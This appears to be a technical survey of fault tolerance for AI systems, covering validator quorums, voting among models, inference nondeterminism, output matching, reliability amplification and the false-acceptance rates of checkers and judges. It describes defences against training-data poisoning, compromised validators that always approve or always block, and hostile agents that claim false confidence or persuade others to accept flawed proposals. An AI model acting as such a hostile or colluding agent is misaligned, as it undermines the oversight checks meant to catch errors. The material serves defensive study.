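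Models with nothing else in common can also rely on the same false information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), He and Yu count how many separate faults it would take to affect enough validators for a decision. Suppose an action needs approval from three of five validators, and three of them read the same out-of-date monitoring data. The count is one, because that source could mislead all three.

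Adding two validators but still requiring three approvals doesn't raise the minimum number of faults needed, since the original three validators are still enough to approve an action. Requiring four approvals raises the minimum to two, provided no single fault can reach four validators. If an action needs m approvals and no fault can reach more than r validators, at least m/r faults are needed, rounded up. For example, if an action needs five approvals and each fault can reach at most two validators, at least three faults are needed.

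Using different models doesn't add independent outputs if they all read the same source. Three copies of one model that read separate sources can handle false evidence better, although they still share the model's faults. For example, before deleting a database copy that seems unused, a system could compare network traffic, signals from the services that use the database, and transaction records.

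This conflicts with the usual advice to give every replica the same copy of an input, since one false document can then mislead them all. A system can reconcile the two by collecting evidence from several sources and then giving every validator the full set.

The count can be too high if the operator overlooks a connection. Two data services that look separate may read from the same database, which lowers the count from two to one when both validators must approve. The count also doesn't reflect how likely each fault is, so three unreliable sources may be worse than two good ones.

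### Voting among models trained on separate data

When an attacker might poison the training data, a designer can sometimes prove a limit on how many models the attacker can affect. The designer divides the training examples into groups that don't overlap and trains one model on each group. Each example then affects only one model, so an attacker who changes r examples can affect at most r models.

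Suppose 100 such models vote on the label for a picture, with 60 votes for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 10 for other labels. Each corrupted model can at most switch from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the lead by two votes. After 15 changes the vote is 45 to 45, and "cat" still wins if ties go to "cat". The result therefore withstands any 15 changes to the training data. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes, its closest rival has n₂, and ties go to the winner, the number of changes it can withstand is

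(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down.

If ties go to the rival, the winner must stay at least one vote ahead, so the designer subtracts 1 from the lead before dividing. For the picture, this gives 14. The designer does the same check for other labels with fewer votes if the tie rule favours them.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the proof to connected data, such as a network of users, where one change can affect several models. If each change can affect at most three, five changes could be enough to corrupt the 15 models in the example.

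The usual calculation assumes that one changed example is enough to make a model switch its vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote seven to three, with ties going to the winner. An attacker has to switch three votes, so the usual calculation guarantees the result against two changes. If each model needs at least 50 changed labels before it switches, the attacker needs at least 150, and the result is safe against 149.

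On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, ten groups analysed this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median case than 1,000 groups under the usual calculation. Fewer groups mean fewer models to train and more examples for each one. But the main results assume infinitely wide neural networks, which are a mathematical idealisation, and an attacker who changes only labels. The models can share features learned from all the pictures, but this is safe only if the pictures are trustworthy.

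Today's language models rarely meet these conditions. Different developers often train on the same web pages, and separately fine-tuned models may start from the same base. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) notes that defences of this kind work in specific settings but don't cover training in general. Even where the guarantee applies, it means only that poisoning can't change the vote. The vote may be wrong without any poisoning, and a single input can still mislead every model, including those trained normally.

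### When one validator can block everything

Raising the number of required approvals protects against wrong approvals but makes good actions easier to block. If seven of ten validators must approve, any four can block an action, and if all ten must approve, any one can. Similarly, a single hostile model can veto every safe output in consensus sampling with s = 1.

Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, simulated both dangers for AI agents that develop software. Validators can pass a task, warn or block it, and one block stops the work however the others vote. The researchers simulated five validators with 70% accuracy, replaced up to five of them with compromised ones, and ran 20,000 trials for each setting.

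When the compromised validators always approved, requiring unanimity worked best. It let through 2.2% of bad tasks with three compromised validators and 14.8% with four, while a majority rule let through 2.2% with only two. But when one validator always blocked, the system rejected every good task under all four voting rules.

The 2.2% figure depends on the remaining validators making independent mistakes. With four compromised validators, the only honest one passes 14.8% of bad tasks. With two honest validators whose mistakes are independent, both pass 14.8% × 14.8%, or 2.2%, of bad tasks. Prifti and colleagues also give a formula for shared mistakes. If three validators each miss 20% of defects, all three miss 0.8% of defects when their errors are independent, but 20% when they always miss the same ones.

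They argue that a false block is better than a false approval, which may go unnoticed. A false block is visible, and a person can find the validator responsible in the log and settle the matter. This is a good argument for software that can wait, but a weaker one if an attacker can trigger blocks faster than people can review them. They suggest a less strict voting rule, among other remedies, but in the simulation no voting rule helped, because a block took effect before the system counted the votes. Another of their remedies, limiting an unproven validator to warnings, avoids this problem.

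A designer could also drop the individual veto and require four approvals out of five. A validator that always refuses then can't block a good action if the other four approve it, and one that always approves can't get a bad action passed unless three others also approve it. In He and Yu's terms, this design works for f = 1 and u = 0 as long as e is at most 2.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

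Some experiments seem to show that language models can tolerate far more faults than the classical limits allow. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, presented at the AAAI conference, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested groups of seven agents, six of which they called Byzantine. When all the agents could exchange answers with one another, the group correctly answered nine of ten school mathematics problems and eight of ten questions from XSTest, a safety test. Results on the safety questions depended heavily on which agents could communicate with each other. The group got only two right when the agents formed a chain, and one when they could communicate only through a faulty agent in the centre.

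The "Byzantine" agents, however, were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. In the fully connected group, 62.9% of the individual mathematics answers were correct before the agents exchanged any. That is 4.4 of the seven agents, so on average more than three of the six supposedly faulty ones were right. The classical limits assume that faulty replicas may all return the worst possible answer, and this experiment didn't test that.

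The researchers then added a measure of confidence. Each agent adopts a more confident neighbour's answer, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, a small program trained on examples of correct and incorrect answers estimates confidence from a model's internal activity. In fully connected groups using this version, only one of the seven agents was right at first, but all seven were right after the exchange, on both sets of ten questions. Because the program acts as a checker, this result shows the value of a good check more than how many faults a vote can tolerate. A perfect score on ten questions is also compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

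In another version, the agents state their own confidence, which a hostile agent can exploit by lying. Lee and colleagues tested this with four strong models, two weaker ones and one hostile agent that always claimed full confidence. They compared it with their own method, in which each agent scores the replies it receives and ignores up to F of those that score lower than its own. These are the average accuracies of the agents in fully connected groups:

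| Method | Questions | Before exchanging answers | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100 mathematics problems | 52.7% | 42.3% |
| Stated confidence | 30 common-sense questions | 69.0% | 14.3% |
| Agents score the replies | 100 mathematics problems | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| Agents score the replies | 30 common-sense questions | 69.5% | 69.5% |

Scoring the replies prevented the collapse but hardly improved accuracy. Scoring also requires the designer to choose F in advance. Lee and colleagues' guarantee covers only the scores, so a wrong reply can still pass the filter if an agent scores it highly.

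*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language models can fail to agree even when a group has at least 3f+1 members, the classical minimum for tolerating f faulty ones. Adding a classical filter, which ignores extreme values, restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other. The filter follows fixed rules, so that part of the process doesn't depend on how the models respond to a prompt. But it only works on values that a program can compare, and written answers don't always provide them.

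## Can outputs be compared when correct answers differ?

Voting counts matching outputs, so it requires a rule for when two outputs match. Exact equality works for labels and whole numbers. But two correct essays, plans or programs are almost never identical, so exact equality may produce no matches even when every output is correct.

A bad rule for matching answers can split the votes for a correct answer. Suppose three of five models answer a question correctly in different words, and the other two give the same wrong sentence. Under exact matching, the wrong sentence wins with two votes because each correct answer gets only one. A bad rule can also group answers that differ in meaning, so that votes for a right answer count toward a wrong one.

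A match between two outputs is weaker evidence that they are correct when fewer outputs are possible. If a program can only return yes or no, two wrong versions always agree. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) therefore distinguishes agreement from correctness. Two essays rarely match, whether they are both right or both wrong.

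Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that correct versions of a program can reach completely different outputs when they compare calculated numbers. Suppose a controller opens a valve when the pressure reaches 100. One version calculates 99.9999 and another 100.0001. Both are accurate enough, but only the second opens the valve. Rounding to whole numbers first would fix this case but not others, since 99.4999 and 99.5001 round to 99 and 100.

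### Why identical copies can differ

With random sampling, identical copies of a model write different replies unless they start their random number generators from the same *seed*. At *temperature 0* the model always takes the most likely token, so the replies should be identical, but they often differ because of the arithmetic and the way servers process requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats this as a separate cause from sampling.

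Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and its graphics processors (GPUs) divide up the additions differently depending on the batch size. The reply a user receives can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

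The lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but the most common reply appeared only 78 times, so a vote that matched whole replies exactly would have found no majority.

Short answers are less likely to change with how requests are batched. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then in changing batches. Replies to the same request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon diverged after the first difference.

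Hardware can also affect outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Jiayi Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and settings. Cooper and colleagues also found that one model's prompt template inserted the current date, so tests that ran past midnight compared replies to different prompts. This made up to 37.6% of prompts appear to give different results on different GPUs.

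### What reproducible replies cost

The direct remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after an improvement. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

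Making one reply reproducible can slow down a whole batch of requests. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible reply, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, recalculates them in blocks of a fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. It does this extra work only for requests that need reproducible replies.

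*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy tokens, and processes each prompt separately. For 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with a fixed order of additions, and 32.6 with CoRun. The method suits busy servers, because with only one active request almost all the work is padding.

A setting labelled "deterministic" may not guarantee identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic only if the same model, set-up, prompt and random state always produce bit-for-bit identical scores for every next token, whatever else the server is doing. They tested four configurations labelled deterministic, drawn from two popular serving programs. Three passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some on Gemma 3 4B. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons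 on seven models, and they proved that it is deterministic under stated assumptions. It runs on one GPU and is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs.

Bit-for-bit comparison is a good way to find a broken machine or an unintended software change, but it can't reveal a mistake that the outputs share. *RENESIS* (2026) describes a circuit-design tool whose two implementations are compared byte by byte, with separate checks to catch shared mistakes. A caller who wants several samples for a vote must give each one a different seed, or they will all be the same.

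### Comparing form, meaning or behaviour

For short answers, a program can first convert everything to a standard form, so that 0.5, 1/2 and 50% all count as one half. However, conversion rules miss formats that nobody foresaw. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a rule-based checker that rejected 0.028672 because the answer key had 448/15625, which is exactly equal. On 500 mathematics questions, the rules rejected 52 correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. With more varied answer formats, rules recognised fewer than 60% of correct answers, according to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). Both studies compared answers with an answer key, but the same problem arises when answers are compared with one another for a vote. Conversion can also make different answers look the same, for example by dropping the units from 5 milligrams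 and 5 grams.

A language model can instead judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which Meyerson and colleagues suggest as an extension of MAKER's exact matching. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) examined 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and a rule-based checker disagreed about complex mathematical answers, and found that o3 was right in 94% of them. But these cases don't include mistakes that both made, and other judges do far worse. On the 500 mathematics questions, one accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones.

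Grouping ten answers involves 45 pairs, each needing such a judgement. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of error on each pair, it has about a 60% chance of making at least one mistake. Its judgements may also be inconsistent. If it matches "about 100" with "about 110", and "about 110" with "about 120", but not "about 100" with "about 120", the groups depend on which pair the system compares first.

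Programs with different code can be compared by their outputs. N-version programming runs every version on each real input and selects a result by vote, which takes a lot of computation if the program will run millions of times. A method that needs less computation is to run all the candidates on a set of test inputs, group those with identical outputs, and keep one program from the largest group.

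Programs grouped together because their outputs match in testing may still differ on other inputs. If two programs differ on 1 input in 1,000, then 200 random tests will miss the difference 82% of the time. Programs with the same outputs may also differ in another important way, for example if one deletes a file that the other keeps. When an input has several correct outputs, such as two equally short routes, this method can put two correct programs in different groups.

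### Medians of noisy numbers

Working sensors seldom give exactly the same reading, so a system can take the median, the middle value when the readings are sorted. With 2f+1 readings and at most f faulty ones, the median either equals a correct reading or lies between two of them. The median has f readings on each side, so if it is faulty, at most f−1 of the others are, and each side has at least one correct reading.

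A value between two correct outputs can be wrong. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by steering 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right. If two working controllers output opposite directions and a faulty third outputs straight ahead, the median is straight ahead, which would drive the car into the obstacle.

Taking a separate median for each part of an output can also produce parts that don't fit together. If three plans each spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero. The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the proposals, would give each project a third of the budget. This uses the whole budget, but a third may not be enough to complete any of the projects.

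Shadmon and Arden, in *Proximal Byzantine Agreement* (2025), use geometric medians for noisy measurements with several components. Their method works as follows:

1. The caller collects values from the replicas and forms every possible group of s values, where s is at least 2f+1.
2. It calculates the geometric median of each group.
3. It estimates how likely each median is to be the true value, given how close the group's values are to it, and returns the likeliest.

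The caller needs s+f values, and f more may never arrive, so the system needs at least s+2f replicas. Since s = 2f+1, that minimum is 4f+1, or five replicas when f = 1.

The method also calculates a region around the output that is certain to contain the geometric median of the correct replicas' values if at most f replicas are faulty. The region is larger when the values are more widely scattered, and a caller can decline to act when it is too large. But if every working thermometer reads two degrees too high, the region may not contain the true temperature.

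Shadmon and Arden put accuracy before agreement, so two callers who receive different sets of values may calculate slightly different outputs. This doesn't matter when only one controller uses the output. In simulations with one faulty replica and bell-shaped data, their method with five replicas was about as accurate as an older method with 13. It relies on correct values scattering around one true value, so it suits repeated measurements better than cases like the car's, where two different directions are both safe.

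### Keeping the passages that answers share

Long texts have no median, but they often share passages. In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) combine such passages with a structure they call a *consensus graph*. They sample five replies from a model and line up the words with an algorithm that biologists use to compare proteins. Word sequences common to all five become fixed points. Between these points, a second model groups passages that have the same meaning. The system keeps every passage that appears in enough of the replies. The second model then corrects the grammar, or abstains if too little remains.

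With a threshold of 0.3, a passage must appear in at least two of the five replies. On biographies by Qwen2.5-72B, this raised the average share of supported facts from 0.68 to 0.72. Part of this gain may come from abstentions, which the researchers gave a perfect score on this measure. They also reported the number of supported facts, which abstentions did not increase, and still found a better balance between share and number than with the other methods they tried.

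The method was more useful on questions with false assumptions. The same model should have declined to answer these, but it answered 25% of them on average. With a threshold of 0.5, which requires three replies out of five, the combined system answered 11%.

Combining passages introduces its own errors. Suppose all five replies recommend a medicine, but only one adds "unless you have kidney disease". The system keeps the recommendation and drops the exception, so the result is more dangerous than the best original reply. A conclusion may also lose the step that justified it, which is why Ghosh and colleagues use a different method for mathematics. Their method looks for points where the replies diverge and has the model check the reasoning there. It then discards the attempts that fail this check and has the model write a new answer from the rest.

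### Three agents that approve one another's proposals

Voters don't have to produce the same output if they can recognise one another's outputs as acceptable. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano based a scheme called *reliability amplification* on this idea. He meant it to accompany methods that combine many weak agents into a stronger one, because such combinations can fail more often than a single agent. If a task uses ten agents and one failure spoils it, a 1% failure rate per agent becomes nearly 10% for the task.

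Christiano assumes that a randomly drawn agent is hostile with probability ε and otherwise sound on every input. The scheme draws three agents, lets them talk, and asks each to propose an action. Each agent then approves any number of the three proposals, and the system picks the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

By the same formula as for three hardware modules, the chance that at least two of the three agents are hostile is

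3ε² − 2ε³.

If each of three agents independently has a chance ε = 1% of being hostile, the chance that at least two are hostile is about 0.03%, and the scheme can't prevent failure in that case. It can help when exactly one agent is hostile, which is much more common, with a chance of about 3%. If the other two agents approve each other's proposals and reject the hostile one, each good proposal gets at least two approvals and the bad one gets only one. The total failure rate is then about 3ε². If each agent approves only its own proposal, the system picks at random, and the failure rate stays at ε.

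Recognizing the bad proposal only some of the time also helps. If the bad proposal wins 10% of the time when one agent is hostile, the total failure rate is about 0.32%, a third of the original. Christiano hoped that repeating the procedure could turn even a small advantage over chance into a large improvement.

With perfect recognition, reliability amplification could outweigh the failures that come from combining agents. If a combination makes failure ten times as likely, an initial failure rate of 0.1% rises to 1%, and amplification reduces it to 0.03%. An initial rate of 1% rises to 10% and falls only to 2.8%, still above the original 1%, so the agents must be fairly reliable to begin with.

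Christiano gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks one of the 100 at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise the other good answers, no procedure can push the failure rate below 1%. Waiting for two identical answers doesn't help, because every answer is equally likely to be repeated, so the first match is still the bad answer 1% of the time. A vote would work if agents with good answers approved all 99 good ones, but then each agent would be acting as a checker.

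The scheme also requires the agents to have roughly equal abilities. A much more capable hostile agent could persuade the others to accept a bad proposal. Even if it couldn't, it might influence the choice between the two sound agents' proposals in favour of one with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. If it is no more capable than they are, they can counter this by favouring the better proposal. All three must also spend time on discussion instead of the task, so the result may be more reliable but less capable.

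The hardest assumption to apply to learned models is that sound agents are sound on every input, because some inputs mislead most copies of a model. Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem.

### Why merging sound plans can fail

A task with several steps adds another difficulty, because an agent may choose its first action as part of a plan that the others don't know. Once the group takes that action, it depends on the agent that proposed it, and the others can't continue if that agent later fails. Christiano answers that the agents must jointly develop a plan that any of them could carry on. It would also be enough for two agents to share a plan, if the third could judge between them when they later disagreed.

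Suppose a company has a set of files on an old server and has rented a new one. There are two sound plans:

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Copy the files to the new server | Delete the files on the old server |
| Stay | Leave the files where they are | Cancel the new server |

A system takes a separate vote on each step, using new samples generated without the result of the other vote. If the model is equally likely to choose either plan, each vote has a 50% chance of going either way, however many samples are used. A quarter of the time, the system leaves the files where they are and then deletes them, so the company loses its files even though every sample followed a sound plan.

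Showing the second group what happened at step 1 would prevent this. MAKER did so by giving each call the current disk positions, and it also gave every call the same strategy. The current state is enough only if it contains everything that later steps depend on.

Using the same voters throughout doesn't always help. Suppose items A, B and C cost $40 each and the budget is $80. One agent wants to buy A and B, another B and C, and the third A and C. Each plan fits the budget, but each item has two votes out of three, so voting on each item separately would mean buying all three for $120.

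When the parts of an output depend on one another, it is safer to choose one complete output, for example by letting the agents approve whole plans. At least one agent will have deliberately put its parts together, and the caller can test the result as a whole. Merging is better when the parts can stand alone, like separate facts in a biography, because each reply may leave some of them out.

The results of Ghosh and colleagues fit this distinction. On biographies written by Qwen, combining shared passages gave 20.8 supported facts per reply, while checking points of disagreement gave 15.3, at almost the same accuracy. On mathematics problems answered by Llama 3.3 70B, checking disagreements did better, with 65% correct compared with 61% for combining passages. An ordinary vote on the final answers scored 59%.

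## How reliable must the check be?

A caller who can't compare outputs with each other can still check each one on its own. If the checker is perfect, one correct output among many attempts is enough. But most real checkers reject some correct outputs and accept some wrong ones, so the caller needs to know how likely an accepted output is to be correct.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a model is right with probability p. The checker accepts a correct output with probability t and a wrong one with probability a, the rate of *false acceptance*. One attempt then gives an accepted correct output with probability pt and an accepted wrong one with probability (1−p)a. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is

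pt / (pt + (1−p)a).

Suppose a checker accepts every correct output and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 300 correct outputs, which all pass, and 700 wrong ones, of which 35 pass, so about 90% of accepted outputs are correct. If the model is right only 5% of the time, 50 correct outputs pass along with 47 or 48 wrong ones, so only about 51% of accepted outputs are correct.

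The same formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that an accepted output is correct are

p/(1−p) × t/a,

so this checker multiplies the model's own odds by 20. A caller who wants 99% of accepted outputs to be correct needs odds of 99 to 1. If the checker accepts every correct output, it can then accept at most 1 in 231 wrong ones when p is 30%, and 1 in 1,881 when p is 5%. The less often the model is right, the better the checker has to be.

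### Why more attempts don't raise accuracy

If the checker rejects an output, the caller can ask for another. This doesn't change p, t or a for the task, so whatever the checker finally accepts has the same chance of being correct. Let s be the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt, which is pt + (1−p)a. With N independent attempts, the caller ends up with a correct output with probability

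(pt/s) × (1 − (1−s)ᴺ).

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that this also holds if the caller makes all N attempts and picks one of the accepted outputs at random. N appears only in the second factor, the chance that the checker accepts anything. With p = 5% and the checker described above, ten attempts give a correct output 33% of the time, a wrong one 31% of the time and no output 36% of the time. Fifty attempts give a correct output 51% of the time and a wrong one 48% of the time.

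Over a mix of tasks, more attempts can make accepted outputs less accurate. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time on half the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest, with the same checker. The easy tasks soon get an accepted output, and further attempts go to the hard ones, where the checker accepts about five wrong outputs for every correct one:

| Attempts allowed per task | Correct output | Wrong output | No output | Accepted outputs that are correct |
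|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 87% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% |
| no limit | 56.0% | 44.0% | 0% | 56% |

If a wrong output costs the caller as much as a correct one gains, the best limit in this example is four attempts.

A system that builds on its own accepted results faces a similar problem. *NOVA (2026)*, a mathematical analysis of automated discovery, shows that if the false acceptance rate stays fixed, invalid results can join the accepted ones faster than new genuine results do. The invalid results can then influence what the system generates next.

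A stricter checker may help where more attempts don't. Many checkers give a score, and the caller chooses the minimum score for acceptance. Suppose a higher minimum lowers t from 100% to 50% and a from 5% to 0.5%. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 100 instead of 20, and at p = 5%, accuracy after acceptance rises from 51% to 84%. But the caller needs about 34 attempts on average to get an accepted output, up from about 10.

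Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that raising the minimum score also improves accuracy only up to a limit if some of the highest-scoring outputs are wrong. That limit generally can't be determined from the results of a few attempts. On one school mathematics question, different checkers gave similar accuracy at first, but their results diverged as the number of attempts grew.

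### Tests of the limit on programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave an early statement of this limit and measured it on short programming tasks. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections that have a few tests for each task and extended versions with many more. They used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests to decide which programs were really correct. For each model, they generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

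Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the extended ones. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For some weaker models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

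Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of attempts when wrong programs do harm. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation was free. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero.

Iyengar repeated part of this work with 17 models and found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass HumanEval's tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 85%, the formula gives an accuracy after acceptance of 88% for the weaker model and 95% for the stronger, because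 the stronger model makes far fewer mistakes, even though a larger share of them pass.

A better checker can change how weak and strong models compare. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used language models to check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the checker, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often made surface errors such as contradicting themselves, whereas a strong model could make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

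On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B alone was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. In a separate case study, a weak model with a strong checker matched a stronger model working alone and used fewer tokens. These results are consistent with the limit, which depends on t/a, and show that a good enough checker can raise that limit above a stronger model's unaided accuracy.

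### What proofs, monitors and tests establish

Of all checkers, a proof checker gives the strongest guarantee, and Stroebl and colleagues treat it as free of false acceptances. Using several proof checkers protects against a bug in one of them, but not against a formal statement that doesn't express what its author meant, because the proof of that statement is valid.

Theorems and specifications are easy to misstate. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so Lean will accept a proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero, such as 3 − 5 = 0. A specification can also be too weak. If its only requirement is that no withdrawal may make an account's balance negative, a program that refuses every withdrawal satisfies it.

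If a task is misstated, the check always accepts an output that satisfies the wrong statement, even if it isn't what was intended. A model that makes many attempts is likely to find such an output if it is easier to produce than the intended one. People can look for misstatements by proving simple facts that should follow from the definitions and by trying examples that should fail.

A simple monitor checks only one property of an output. If a monitor stops an insulin pump from delivering more than 2 units an hour, a dose it accepts is within that limit but may still be wrong for the patient. The monitor's false acceptance rate can be close to zero for doses above the limit and close to 100% for wrong doses below it.

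A test suite shows only that a program gives the expected results on the inputs it contains. This remains a problem for much more capable systems than those Stroebl and colleagues tested. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent tries to solve 500 real programming problems by writing a *patch* (a change to existing software) for each, and tests are used to check whether the patch works. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for about half the problems and applied them to patches from the 30 best agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed before. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

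Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair (2026)*, Yu and colleagues initially found that some new tests for 53 of the 500 problems required details specific to the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests, but the 19.78% figure still depends on the remaining tests being correct. The paper also describes OpenAI's review of 138 of these problems, chosen because models solved them in some runs but not in others. Experienced engineers reviewed each problem at least six times and found tests that required one particular implementation, or features that the problem description never mentioned.

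*SWEPatchTest (2026)* measured how often generated tests accept wrong patches and reject correct ones on 619 tasks. The set-up that caught the most wrong patches, 88.57%, accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Its t/a, the acceptance rate for correct patches divided by the rate for wrong ones, is about 4.4. A checker that accepts every correct patch and 23% of the wrong ones has about the same ratio.

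Rejecting correct outputs matters most when the caller has only one attempt. In one of Iyengar's comparisons, an agent solved 32.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems in a single attempt. Discarding every patch that a model-based checker scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%. The comparison counts a discarded patch as a failure, so it doesn't show that discarding was a mistake for a caller for whom a wrong patch is worse than none.

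### Models as judges

A language model can judge essays, plans and other outputs that no proof checker or test suite covers. Its approval is not proof, so a caller has to measure how reliable it is. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.8. If a model is right half the time, about 65% of its accepted answers would be correct.

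Judges are especially likely to accept errors they would make themselves. Kim and colleagues compared models' answers with a judge's own answers and counted matches as correct. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will reject the right answer.

For example, suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and another model on 60%. Both are wrong on 18% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. The judge accepts a correct answer on 58% of questions and a wrong one on 10.8%, so almost 1 in 6 accepted answers is wrong. It would also estimate the model's accuracy at 68.8% instead of 60%.

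A judge that writes out its reasoning may still rely on its own answer. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongly rejected answers involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. Accuracy rose steadily with the judge's capability on problems of medium difficulty but hardly at all on hard ones.

Having a judge choose among answers doesn't necessarily improve on a majority vote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested this with small models in four multi-agent systems. A plain judge had slightly lower average accuracy than a majority vote in three of the four. They then trained a judge not to favour popular answers and had it compare the solutions where their reasoning diverged. This scored about 3 percentage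 points higher than voting.

There is some evidence that checking is easier for models than solving. In *Hard2Verify (2025)*, three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own work. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the judgements contained some information about which steps were correct. However, the comparison doesn't show how many wrong steps passed.

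A judge's failure to find an error is weaker evidence than a proof. *Theorist Toolbox (2026)* describes economic theory research in which one model tries to refute another's claims. It warns that surviving these attempts doesn't guarantee that a claim is correct. If both models accept the same flawed step, the error goes unnoticed.

### When the answer key is wrong

To measure t and a, a tester has to know which outputs are correct, but the reference answers may contain errors too. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, checking the answers against solutions by experts in each area. They at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. On rechecking, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, all the disputed answers proved right. Astra's final score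 with internet access was 49 out of 50.

Two of the questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so Chandra and colleagues accepted the different choices the agents had made. To avoid relying on a model to decide whether two formulas were equivalent, they had the agents calculate numerical values.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, independently of the model's mistakes. If the model is right half the time, about 3% of the answers marked wrong are really right, but if it is right 98% of the time, about 60% are. Re-examining only the questions where the model and the key disagree misses cases where both make the same mistake.

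Stroebl and colleagues had a related problem with their extended tests. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. They left these tasks out because the usual cause was a fault in how the tests compared large numbers.

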